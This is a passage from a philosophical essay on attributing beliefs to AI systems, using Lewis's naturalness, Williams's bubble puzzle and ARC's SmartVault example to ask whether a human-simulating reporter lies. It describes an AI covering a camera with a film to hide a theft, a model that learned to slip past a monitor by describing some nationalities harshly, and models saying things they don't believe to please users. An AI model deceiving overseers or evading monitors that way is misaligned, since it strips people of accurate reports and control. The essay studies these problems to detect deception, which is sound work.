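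The trick works for any consistent theory if the world contains enough things, though a longer theory needs longer lists of things and pairs. Putnam concludes that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Lewis finds this incredible and takes the argument to show that a correct interpretation must do more than make a theory true.

One might reply that "is on" refers to the relation that caused people to start using the phrase. Putnam answers that this is just more theory, because if the guard adds a sentence about causes to her theory, we can reinterpret "cause" too. Lewis replies that the interpretation has to respect the causal links themselves, not just make a sentence about them true, just as a club for adults can't admit a child by reinterpreting the word "adult" in its rules.

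### Natural properties

Lewis accepts that there must be some such constraint, but he looks for it in the things our words might refer to, not in causal connections. He calls a property natural if it marks a real similarity between things rather than an arbitrary grouping. The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be meant. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. Lewis ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. In Nelson Goodman's example, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.

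The deviant meaning of "is on" is very unnatural, because it leaves out every other pair of things arranged in the same way. Resting on something is a much more natural meaning, so the guard's first sentence is false after all. Lewis doesn't think the most natural interpretation is always correct, though, since people had words for cats and puddles long before they had words for the properties of quarks. He thinks the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between naturalness and making the theory true. He admits that the way to weigh the two is vague, and he expects some indeterminacy as a result.

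The problem also arises for unspoken thoughts. Lewis argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that an interpreter can assign absurd beliefs and still explain everything a person does, by assigning equally absurd desires to match. He therefore makes naturalness part of charity, which means an interpreter should presume that people believe emeralds are green rather than grue, and that they want a long life rather than one whose ideal length depends on the day of the week they were born.

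### The diamond and the human verdict

A diamond consists of carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, so the chain of definitions from physics to "diamond" is fairly short. "Vault" needs a longer chain, because whether a building is a vault depends partly on what people use it for. "A human who saw this would say that the diamond is in the vault" needs a still longer chain, because we would also have to define human beings, seeing, saying, and the ways people draw conclusions from footage. Schwarz (2006) makes a similar comparison in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, where being a tiger is more natural than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance.

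Naturalness therefore seems to favour the world reading for both reporters. For the direct translator, this reading already fit better. For the human simulator, the two readings fit equally well, so naturalness favours the patched world reading, on which the simulator has a false belief about the diamond after an expert robbery. The patch, "except where the footage would fool a person", doesn't make that belief less natural, because it describes when the simulator is wrong, not what it believes.

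This is the result we want for a guard who is fooled by the footage, but it would be wrong for some other people. Suppose a quiz show contestant has to guess what most people said in a survey. She answers "yes" when asked whether a whale is a fish, because she expects that most people said so. The proposition that whales are fish is more natural than any proposition about a survey, but it would be silly to say that she believes it, since we know the rules of the game and she would answer differently at home.

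So naturalness should only be a default. *Lewis on magnetism* quotes a 1993 footnote in which Lewis writes that the more eligible candidate "wins by default" when we do nothing to favour the less eligible one. If we have only the simulator's answers about the vault, the default favours reading them as about the diamond. Evidence that the simulator is playing something like the contestant's game could override that default.

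### Simple for whom?

How simple an idea is depends on which ideas we start with. Let D mean that the diamond is there, V that a person who saw the footage would say so, and F that the footage would lead a person to the wrong answer. If people always answer yes or no, then:

V = (D and not F) or (F and not D)

D = (V and not F) or (F and not V)

Defining V in terms of D and F is complicated, but defining D in terms of V and F is equally complicated. An AI could start with V and F. If it had learned mostly from human judgements, it might have a single variable for the verdict and register the diamond only through a combination of the verdict and signs of tampering. The human-verdict reading would then be simpler in the AI's own terms.

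Lewis faced the same difficulty in his account of laws of nature, which he identifies with the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. He points out that we can make any system look simple by inventing a predicate that applies to everything in just those worlds where the system holds. We can then state the whole system by saying that everything satisfies the predicate. He therefore compares systems only when their basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties. If we do the same with contents, it doesn't matter which variables the AI has, because diamonds are more natural than verdicts about diamonds, whoever is thinking about them.

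That can seem too rigid. If a program has learned only from millions of jewellers' appraisals and predicts what the next one will say, it would be odd to insist that its states are about crystals mainly because crystals are closer to physics. Lewis can reply that his version of charity also takes the subject's history into account, and this program's history consists entirely of appraisals. The SmartVault system has had to forecast what happens when it moves machinery around a room, so beliefs about objects in the room are more reasonable for it.

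Naturalness could also be measured by how much evidence it takes to form a belief, rather than by the length of a definition. *Epistemological Naturalness* (Drobňák 2018) attributes this view to the philosopher Brian Weatherson. By this standard, a reporter whose training labels were all human verdicts might need less evidence to form beliefs about verdicts than about diamonds. Schwarz thinks Lewis was too quick to dismiss standards relative to a subject or a language as circular. But to use the system's own standard of simplicity, an interpreter must first know which of its states stand for diamonds and which for verdicts, and that is what she was trying to find out.

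### When the system's concepts differ from ours

The AI might have no concept that matches "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching its concepts to ours ontology identification, and consider it a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the predictor sorts stones only by how they reflect light, and so puts diamonds and good fakes into a single category, "glitterstones". Every glitterstone in training was a diamond, and the reporter learned to say "The diamond is there" whenever a glitterstone was on the pedestal. If a thief then replaces the diamond with a good fake, the reporter still says the diamond is there.

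Diamonds have more in common with each other than glitterstones do, so a defender of naturalness might conclude that the reporter mistakenly believes there is a diamond on the pedestal. But nothing in the system has ever distinguished diamonds from fakes, so it seems at least as reasonable to say that the reporter correctly believes there is a glitterstone.

Schwarz objects to a similar result for words. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a much more natural class. If naturalness mattered enough in determining meaning, "poiu" would apply only to them, and neither Schwarz nor anybody else would know it. He thinks that words can't have such secret meanings, because a community's sentences mean what its members use them to communicate.

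Schwarz has another explanation for cases in which naturalness seems to correct us. According to a familiar story, people called whales fish until scientists discovered that this was wrong. If that is what happened, Schwarz says, it was because speakers already assumed that a fish must resemble other fish in biology and ancestry as well as looks, so they were wrong by their own standards. We can apply the same test to the reporter by giving the system a chemical analysis of the fake. If it then stops saying that the diamond is there, that is some reason to think its earlier answer was a mistake about diamonds. If it accepts the analysis but still says that the diamond is there, it is better interpreted as talking about glitterstones. On this approach, the reporter's disposition to correct itself determines the right interpretation, and naturalness isn't needed.

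The AI's concepts may also be more natural than ours. The predictor in the Game of Life tracks single cells, the most basic things in that world, while the people there think about large patterns of cells. Several ways of matching patterns to the people's words might agree in every ordinary case but disagree when, for example, an object breaks in two. Naturalness might not favour one of these over the others. This would be the moderate indeterminacy that Lewis accepts, quite unlike the disagreement between a reading about a diamond and a reading about a human verdict.

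### The bubble puzzle

If dispositions can settle the case of the glitterstones, interpretationists may wonder whether they need naturalness. Lewis thought they did, because of an argument he only sketched. Williams (2016) worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism*. Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. We would say that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will help. On a deviant interpretation, Karl believes that there is nothing but void beyond his immediate surroundings, his "bubble", and he wants to be rich in a world like that.

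A numerical example shows why Karl's behaviour can't rule this out. The table gives each possible world a credence (how probable he thinks it is) and a value (how much he would like it).

| World | Credence and value, ordinary interpretation | Credence and value, bubble interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Karl hits the seesaw, normal world outside | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 |
| Karl hits the seesaw, void outside | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 |
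| Karl does nothing, normal world outside | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, −100 |
| Karl does nothing, void outside | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 0 |

On the ordinary interpretation, the expected value of hitting the seesaw is

(0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × −100) / 0.5 = 7.8,

and the expected value of doing nothing is −2. The bubble interpretation swaps the entries for worlds that Karl's evidence and actions don't distinguish. The same terms appear in each sum, so the results are still 7.8 and −2, and Karl should still hit the seesaw. Williams proves that this holds generally, including after Karl has learned more, because any evidence he could get would be the same in both worlds of a pair.

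This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, in which we first ask how probable each background situation is, whatever Karl does, and then what his act would bring about in each. Suppose we swap only the two worlds in which he hits the seesaw. Void and normality outside now each have a total credence of 0.5, and the causal value of hitting the seesaw falls from 7.8 to

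0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −100 = −45.

So Lewis's sketch, which swaps worlds one pair at a time, fails on his own theory of rational choice. But if we swap both pairs, as in the table, the two backgrounds also exchange probabilities, and the causal values are again 7.8 and −2. Williams shows how to make such exchanges in general.

An interpretationist who relied only on rational choice and evidence would have to say there is no fact about whether Karl has beliefs about the world beyond his bubble. The bubble's size depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence is that there is a star in the sky, the bubble includes the star, but if his evidence is only a pattern of light, it may be no larger than Karl. Williams describes two responses. We can follow Berkeley and deny that there is a world beyond experience, or follow Lewis and look for a further constraint, such as naturalness.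 Williams favours a version of Lewis's strategy but thinks it is harder to carry out than people have realised.

The human-verdict reading also replaces beliefs about the world with beliefs about something closer to the evidence, and compensates by assigning different desires. How far the parallel goes depends on which reporter we interpret. The direct translator gives different answers when the diamond is safe and when an expert robbery leaves the same footage, so we can't be sure that swapping these cases preserves its behaviour. The simulator answers "yes" in both. If its evidence is only the footage, we can swap them, and the puzzle applies to the simulator just as it does to Karl. But if its evidence includes the predictor's state, that evidence differs between the two cases even though its answer is the same, and Williams's result doesn't guarantee that the swap is harmless.

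The human-verdict reading also differs from a strict bubble reading. It makes the reporter's answers about what a person would say, and people are outside the reporter's bubble. A strict bubble reading would make the answers about the footage alone, or about the numbers that reach the reporter. So anyone who rejects the world reading because the reporter's evidence stops at the footage should reject the human-verdict reading for the same reason. And since the puzzle arises for everybody, whatever constraint gives Karl beliefs about distant stars should also be available when we interpret a reporter.

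### Objections to naturalness

Schwarz doubts that the constraint has to be naturalness. When somebody orders mushroom soup, we don't suppose that they want a saucer of mud and think ordering soup is the way to get one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, but we reject this interpretation because people don't usually want mud. Schwarz thinks such ordinary charity might also exclude most other strange interpretations, including ones on which the soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking.

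Relying on charity without naturalness works better for people than for AI systems. We know what people usually want, but we don't know this about networks that have learned from human labels. It would be unsurprising for a reporter to have a basic desire to say whatever a human would say, though such a desire would be peculiar in a person. So without naturalness, charity may do little to support the reading about the world, or may even count against it. Lewis's naturalness constraint doesn't depend on the subject being like us, so an interpretationist has more reason to want it for AI reporters than in the cases Schwarz discusses.

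Schwarz also objects that ordinary people don't treat fundamental physics as the authority on what anyone believes. This is awkward for Lewis, who wanted the principles of interpretation to be platitudes. He could answer that the platitude is only that people tend to think in terms of real similarities, and that we learn from physics which similarities are real. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations. Schwarz worries that we can interpret any consistent theory as being about numbers, and it is far from obvious that numerical properties are unnatural.

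Philosophers also dispute what Lewis himself believed. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson describes what he calls the orthodox interpretation, on which a predicate means roughly the most natural property that is more or less consistent with how people use it. Schwarz argued in "Against Magnetism" (2014) that this was never Lewis's considered view. Lewis said in 1984 that he was discussing language on Putnam's terms and that it would be better to start with thought. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride replied with passages from Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 that says fairly determinate content requires "reference magnetism". Schwarz answers that Lewis could have meant that naturalness affects words indirectly, through thoughts, but he concedes that the 1993 footnote is the strongest evidence against him.

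If Schwarz is right, naturalness bears directly on what the reporter believes, but it affects the public meaning of the reporter's sentences only through the thoughts of the people who use those sentences.

### Which reporter will training produce?

Naturalness helps to determine what a given reporter's answers are about. Developers have a different problem, which is to make training produce the direct translator in the first place. ARC considered adding penalties for complexity and computing time, so that training would minimise

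L + λC + μT,

where L is the loss, C measures how complicated the reporter is, T is how long it takes to answer, and the developers choose the weights λ and μ. If the labels are correct, L is the same for both reporters, and the penalties break the tie.

Simplicity and naturalness could favour either reading. The translator does not have to draw conclusions from footage, but its translation may be long and slow if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) include many counterexamples that depend on the human simulator being much simpler and faster than the translator.

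ARC received 197 proposals for better training methods and gave prizes to 32. One winner, Sam Marks, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, a thief might carry out a series of robberies, each time raising a screen in front of the camera to show it a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second in the first robbery, and the time halves with each robbery after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, because almost the same thing happens in both. The simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine but still there in the tenth. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little.

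ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the list only slightly, but may change whether it describes the diamond as safe or stolen. The direct translator's answer should then change abruptly, and a human simulator might easily be more continuous. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

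Lewis measures a content's naturalness by its distance from fundamental physics, while a complexity penalty measures the size of a computation. A diamond can be close to physics even if it takes an enormous network to find one in the predictor's state. So we can't conclude that training will tend to produce the translator just because diamonds are more natural than human verdicts. A penalty that favoured the simulator also wouldn't show that the simulator's answers are about human verdicts. They might be false answers about the diamond, which a simple network can also give.

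## What do the system's other actions show about its beliefs?

The human simulator and a guard who trusts the footage give the same answers to questions about the vault, so their answers give an interpreter no reason to treat them differently. But the guard's other actions are also evidence of what she believes. If she knew the diamond was gone, she would call the police, so if she keeps drinking her tea, that is good evidence that the footage has fooled her. Interpretationists look for the beliefs and desires that make sense of everything an agent does, and answering questions is usually a small part of that.

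Whether the simulator does anything besides answer questions depends on whether we count the reporter alone or the whole AI as the agent. The whole AI also forecasts the results of possible actions and carries some of them out. There is a good case for interpreting the whole AI, since we interpret a person's speech together with her other actions.

### The argument from action

Suppose a thief is about to break in, and the AI finds two plans. It could lock the inner door, but the thief would cut through it and the camera would show an empty pedestal. Or it could let the thief take the diamond while it holds a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the diamond. Raising the screen uses a little energy, which the AI prefers to save when it can. It raises the screen. The owner then asks whether the diamond is there, and the human simulator answers "yes". We can argue as follows:

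1. The best interpretation of an agent makes sense of its actions as well as its answers.
2. The AI raised the screen, which is worth the energy only if the pedestal would otherwise look empty.
3. It would have left the screen down if no thief had been coming, and it would have chosen another plan if the film had been unconvincing.
4. The best explanation is that the AI wants good footage and believes that the film is hiding a theft.
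5. So the AI believes that the diamond is gone, and its "yes" conflicts with that belief.

Robert Stalnaker's account of belief in *Inquiry* (1984) supports the fourth step. Goldstein and Levinstein quote it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) as an example of interpretationist thinking. Roughly, you believe something if you tend to act in ways that would get you what you want if it and your other beliefs were true. Raising the screen gets the AI better footage if a thief is taking the diamond, and wastes energy if the diamond is safe.

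The third premise is essential, because behaviour can succeed by fooling someone even when no belief lies behind it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching whether the dog whines just the same when its owner is clearly sceptical, which would suggest a habit. We can test the AI in a similar way.

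| What we change | An AI that believes the film hides the theft | An AI with a habit of raising the screen when a thief appears |
|---|---|---|
| We add a second camera | Covers both cameras | Covers the first camera |
| We move the camera to the opposite wall | Moves the screen | Puts the screen in the old place |
| The thief turns back at the gate | Leaves the screen down | Raises the screen |

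Smith and colleagues also discuss a real model whose behaviour is harder to classify. Farquhar and colleagues trained it to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which then made the decision. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to hide what it was doing, or it might just have had a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but think only further investigation could settle it.

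### A planner that only wants good footage

The SmartVault's planner tampers with the camera only because the forecast footage looks good. Christiano and colleagues say the prediction model "knows" about the tampering, but they put "knows" in quotation marks. A sceptic might say that the AI believes only that certain actions will produce good footage, and has no beliefs about thieves or diamonds.

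Dennett has a principle that seems to support the sceptic. As Frankish (2024) explains it in *What are large language models doing?*, we shouldn't attribute more specific beliefs than we need for prediction. On this principle, a simple thermostat doesn't believe that the room is too hot, only that something is too something.

The sceptic's description doesn't predict much. If all we know is that the AI does whatever it believes will produce good footage, we can't tell whether the screen will go up tonight. To predict that, we must either run all the forecasts ourselves or suppose that the AI takes account of the thief, the pedestal and the camera. The planner's narrow goal limits what we can say it wants much more than what we can say it believes. That goal also fits well with the motive we would need to call the simulator's answer a lie, because an AI that wants footage people like might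 well want to give answers people would agree with.

This reply is hasty. Suppose the owner has the predictor's forecasts as a list of numbered plans, each with a score, and carries out plan 4,817 because it has the highest score. He would raise the screen on the same nights as the AI without knowing that the film was hiding anything.

Unlike the owner, the AI contains the predictor. The owner also has many other dispositions that show his ignorance. He would be astonished to find the pedestal empty, and he would have called the police if he had known about the thief. An AI that does nothing except choose footage has no such dispositions, so we have less evidence of what it believes.

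Giving the AI another job would help show what it believes. Suppose it also has to send a robot to fetch the diamond for cleaning every Monday, and it wants the robot to come back with the diamond. If it sends the robot to the thief's flat after the robbery, it is using what it has learned about the theft for a purpose unrelated to footage, and it would be hard to deny that it believes the diamond is in the flat. If it sends the robot to the empty pedestal, the sceptic has a much better case, because what the predictor registers about the theft affects only the footage the AI chooses.

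### Separate beliefs for acting and speaking

Even if the AI acts on the belief that the diamond is gone, it might still be sincere when it says that the diamond is there. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls that he used to believe three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he means to within 20 degrees, so these beliefs were inconsistent. But he never believed all three together. His beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

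Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that this is common. One of his examples is a friend who was watching a film when the power went out. The friend decided to check his email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. He knew that computers need electricity, but he didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do. Another example is Lucille, who can't say what the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* is called, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name is Gretl. No single degree of confidence explains both responses. Egan lists Stalnaker's *Inquiry* among earlier works that appeal to fragments, in particular to explain how people can fail to believe what follows from their other beliefs.

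The AI with the human simulator looks like another example. We might explain the screen by saying that the AI gives the diamond a 2 per cent chance of being on the pedestal, but a sincere "yes" would require something like 98 per cent. Perhaps one fragment of its beliefs guides its plans and another guides its answers, in which case its "yes" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

If we could divide the beliefs of any agent whose words conflicted with its actions, though, we could never conclude that someone was lying. A thief with the diamond in his sock may tell the police that he has never seen it, but we wouldn't say that the part of him that talks believes this. What he knows affects what he says. He steers the police away from his shoes, and he would give his accomplice a different answer. The human simulator, by contrast, gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or stolen,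 as long as the footage is the same. So it makes more sense to divide the AI's beliefs than the thief's.

Even so, the AI's beliefs would be more deeply divided than Lewis's or those of Egan's friend. The friend slapped his forehead when the computer didn't start, but the AI would never have such a moment of recognition. If we asked why it had raised the screen, the human simulator would answer like someone who had watched the footage and couldn't follow the AI's plan. If no question or event could bring the two fragments together, it may be better to interpret the reporter as a separate system. In that case, we could no longer use the planner's choices to work out what the reporter's answers are about.

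The same planner is easier to interpret if it comes with a direct translator. A single set of beliefs then explains both the screen and the answer "no", and we need to add only a desire to answer truthfully. With the human simulator, we have to add a desire to agree with people or a lasting division in what the AI believes. The two AIs therefore differ in their beliefs or desires, even if they act identically in the vault except when answering questions. This leaves open whether the human simulator's answers are lies about the diamond, mistakes about it, or truths about what people would say.

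### Do language models have attitudes?

The SmartVault is imaginary. Most of the AI systems people question every day are language models, and the argument from action applies to them only if they have beliefs and desires.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a view that the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others have defended. It holds that language models are a technology for passing on what people have written, like libraries or printing presses. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does, even if the machine made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald think that much of what language models write could get its meaning in a similar way, including sentences that nobody has written before.

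A model's reference to a person is harder to explain as copied from its training data when the model invents the name. GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is clearly Robespierre, but it is unlikely that anybody had called him Marion Starlight before.

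Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the intentions of the model's creators, trainers, users or readers explain why the name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. For instance, they think the name would still refer to him if a random text generator had produced the prompt, so that no user intended anything. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This would also help us predict the model's answers to further questions about Marion Starlight. For an interpretationist, that is evidence that the model really has intentions, along with beliefs and desires.

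The evidence is all text, however, and Frankish argues that text supports attributing only a narrow range of attitudes. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he was married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, language models have millions of beliefs.

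Frankish thinks language models have just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, which aims at producing replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. They have no needs that informing or advising us would satisfy, so he sees no reason to say that they want to do these things. In his words, they are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He accepts that if we had only people's words to go on, we might do just as well to interpret them as playing the chat game too. We attribute more desires to people because their words are connected with so much else that they do.

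Frankish also considers whether ChatGPT's beliefs are about Balzac or about which sentences make good moves in the game. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies, and that they would then be two ways of saying the same thing. If he is right, the same is true of the patched world reading and the human-verdict reading of a reporter that only answers questions. There would be no further fact about whether the reporter was mistaken about the diamond or right about the human verdict.

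Frankish was writing about chatbots, but many language models now do more than chat. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain file contains an error and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein have doubts, because the user sets the agent's goals and many agents remember nothing from one session to the next. The first doubt doesn't seem very serious, since an employee who gets her goals from her manager still has them. The second doesn't apply to agents with lasting memories, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs.

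Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a goal. They reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that there might be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which often says things it doesn't believe. The second reply makes a language model resemble a human simulator that lies to agree with people. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models are disposed to act in the ways that belief and desire require.

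### What makes belief hard to attribute?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into these problems when they tried to evaluate deception detectors, including ones that read a model's internal state. They needed clear examples of models that were deceiving someone and models that weren't. They adopted Dennett's intentional stance, but found that even on this undemanding view, it is often unclear what a model believes.

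It is hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its actions, partly because we don't know what it wants. If we know any two of what an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. We can be fairly sure that a hungry dog wants food, so if it walks past a closed cupboard full of food, it probably doesn't know what is inside. With a language model, we are usually uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals.

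Another reason is that the system's apparent beliefs change with the context. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop saying it was Qwen, though strong evidence could persuade it otherwise. They didn't have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that it was not lying.

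For comparison, another test has Gemini play a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini told the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. In scenarios from this test, it almost always dropped the role when researchers told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself. So a false statement can come from a changed belief, a role or a lie, and it may not be possible to tell which from the statement alone.

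The third difficulty is that a chatbot's only actions are what it says. We can catch a human liar when his actions contradict his words. If a chatbot says one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, we may have no way to tell which statement reflects what it believes. Smith and colleagues think that agents that use tools could provide better evidence, although we would have to rule out more possible explanations of their behaviour.

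Interpretationists accept that beliefs may remain somewhat indeterminate even when the intentional stance works well. If you say that you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is in your coat or on a table. This indeterminacy is harmless because either belief would place the keycard at home. It would matter much more if there were no fact about whether a reporter believed that the diamond was there or only that a person would say it was.

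### Sixteen questions about one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a more encouraging answer. They tested whether we can predict what a model will say and decide by attributing a single degree of belief to it. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
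- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

They gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the outcome was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further instructions. The rest came in three forms, with four versions of each. For example, a model might have to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent, or decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Or it might learn that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. These should all lead to the same decision. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain from the bet is

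4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1,

which is positive if p is more than 20 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder assume that behind a model's 16 answers about a case there is one number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For each decision prompt j, the probability that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The number βⱼ has to be positive, so that a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose this value is 0.2 and βⱼ is 4. The model will then recommend screening about 4 per cent of the time if z is 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if z is 0.5.

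Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model had responded to them differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower.

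| | Models in the study |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Others | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B |

For the strongest models, the equation's predictions remained accurate for a form of decision or an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. A single question about probability was almost as informative as all the other prompts together. Weaker models were often more reluctant to say yes when the same choice was presented as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect.

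Rewording a decision made little difference to the best models, which answers part of the worry about instability. But this doesn't contradict Smith and colleagues, because the prompts specified what to aim for, such as avoiding missed cases, and so removed much of the uncertainty about the models' goals. They also didn't include instructions to play a deceptive character or statements that the model was a different one. And when Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came first. A model's beliefs about a case may therefore differ from one conversation to another.

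The 13 decisions were also only text. No patient was screened and no bet paid out, so the study shows that the models' recommendations agree with their stated probabilities, but not that their words agree with their actions.

The study also could not distinguish beliefs about the world from beliefs about human verdicts. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having kidney disease, but a doctor who saw the same profile would have only an 8 per cent chance of saying so. A model that treated every prompt as a question about the disease would recommend screening at thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, while one that treated every prompt as a question about the doctor's verdict would recommend it only at 5 per cent. A single number accounts perfectly for each model's responses, 0.30 for the first and 0.08 for the second, but the equation does not determine what that number is a degree of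 belief in.

Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second number, which didn't improve the predictions. But none of the prompts asked what a person would say, so a separate belief about human verdicts would have been hard to detect. Smolin and Wilder also used the true outcomes to check whether a model's decisions contained information about the world that z had missed. The most capable models' decisions contained very little. This is some evidence that those models don't treat some prompts as about the disease and others as about the doctor, but a model that treated all 16 as about the doctor could pass the same check.

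A better test would use cases that doctors predictably get wrong and offer two bets on each. One would pay if a laboratory test found the disease, and the other if a panel of doctors who had seen only the profile diagnosed it. A direct translator would treat the two bets differently. A human simulator would treat them alike, but so would a model that sincerely shared the doctors' mistake. To tell the simulator from the mistaken model, we would need to see the model act on its knowledge of the disease in some other situation, as the vault's AI would act on its knowledge of the theft if it sent its robot to the thief's flat.

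## Could reporters that agree on every input still differ in content?

After an expert robbery, the SmartVault's two reporters give different answers, which an interpreter can use to tell them apart. If a translator and a simulator instead gave the same answer to every question on every input, no interpreter could tell them apart by questioning them. They would differ only in how they arrived at their answers.

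A simulator and a translator could agree on every input in two ways. One is for the simulator to imitate a judge who is right about the diamond on every input the reporter can receive, even if she is wrong about other things, such as the weather. The predictor must also be right about the diamond, because the translator only reports what the predictor has worked out. Even this limited infallibility is hard to meet. If the input could include news that the judge was drunk and had misread the footage, the simulator would repeat her mistake and the translator wouldn't.

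The other way is for one reporter to be a lookup table of the other's answers. If the input is ten yes-or-no facts, someone can run the translator on all 1,024 possible inputs, record its answers, and build a device that looks them up. The device agrees with the translator on every input, but it neither locates a diamond nor works out what anyone would say.

### Two propositions

"The diamond is there" and "the judge would say that the diamond is there" express different propositions even if the judge is always right. In some possible worlds the diamond is gone, but the judge, who has had a stroke, says it is there. So the interpreter has two contents to choose from, but it doesn't follow that she can assign one to the translator and the other to the simulator.

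She won't find a difference in the reporters' behaviour by considering a world where the judge goes wrong. If news of the stroke can't reach them, they receive the same inputs as before and give the same answers. After a theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone. So does the simulator, which computes what the judge would have concluded when she was well. Both answers are true if they are about the diamond, and false if they are about what the judge would say now. This slightly favours the world reading, but it does so equally for both reporters. Any difference in content must come from how they compute their answers.

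### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that how a system produces its behaviour can matter even if no possible behaviour would reveal it. Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. His opponent thinks that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Block grants the opponent the word "capacity" because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still have the capacity to reply sensibly, though they are not disposed to.

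We can set out the argument like this:

1. A machine could have the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks just by looking up its replies in a list.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence.
4. An intelligent being could have the same capacity and differ from the machine only in how it produced its replies.
5. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

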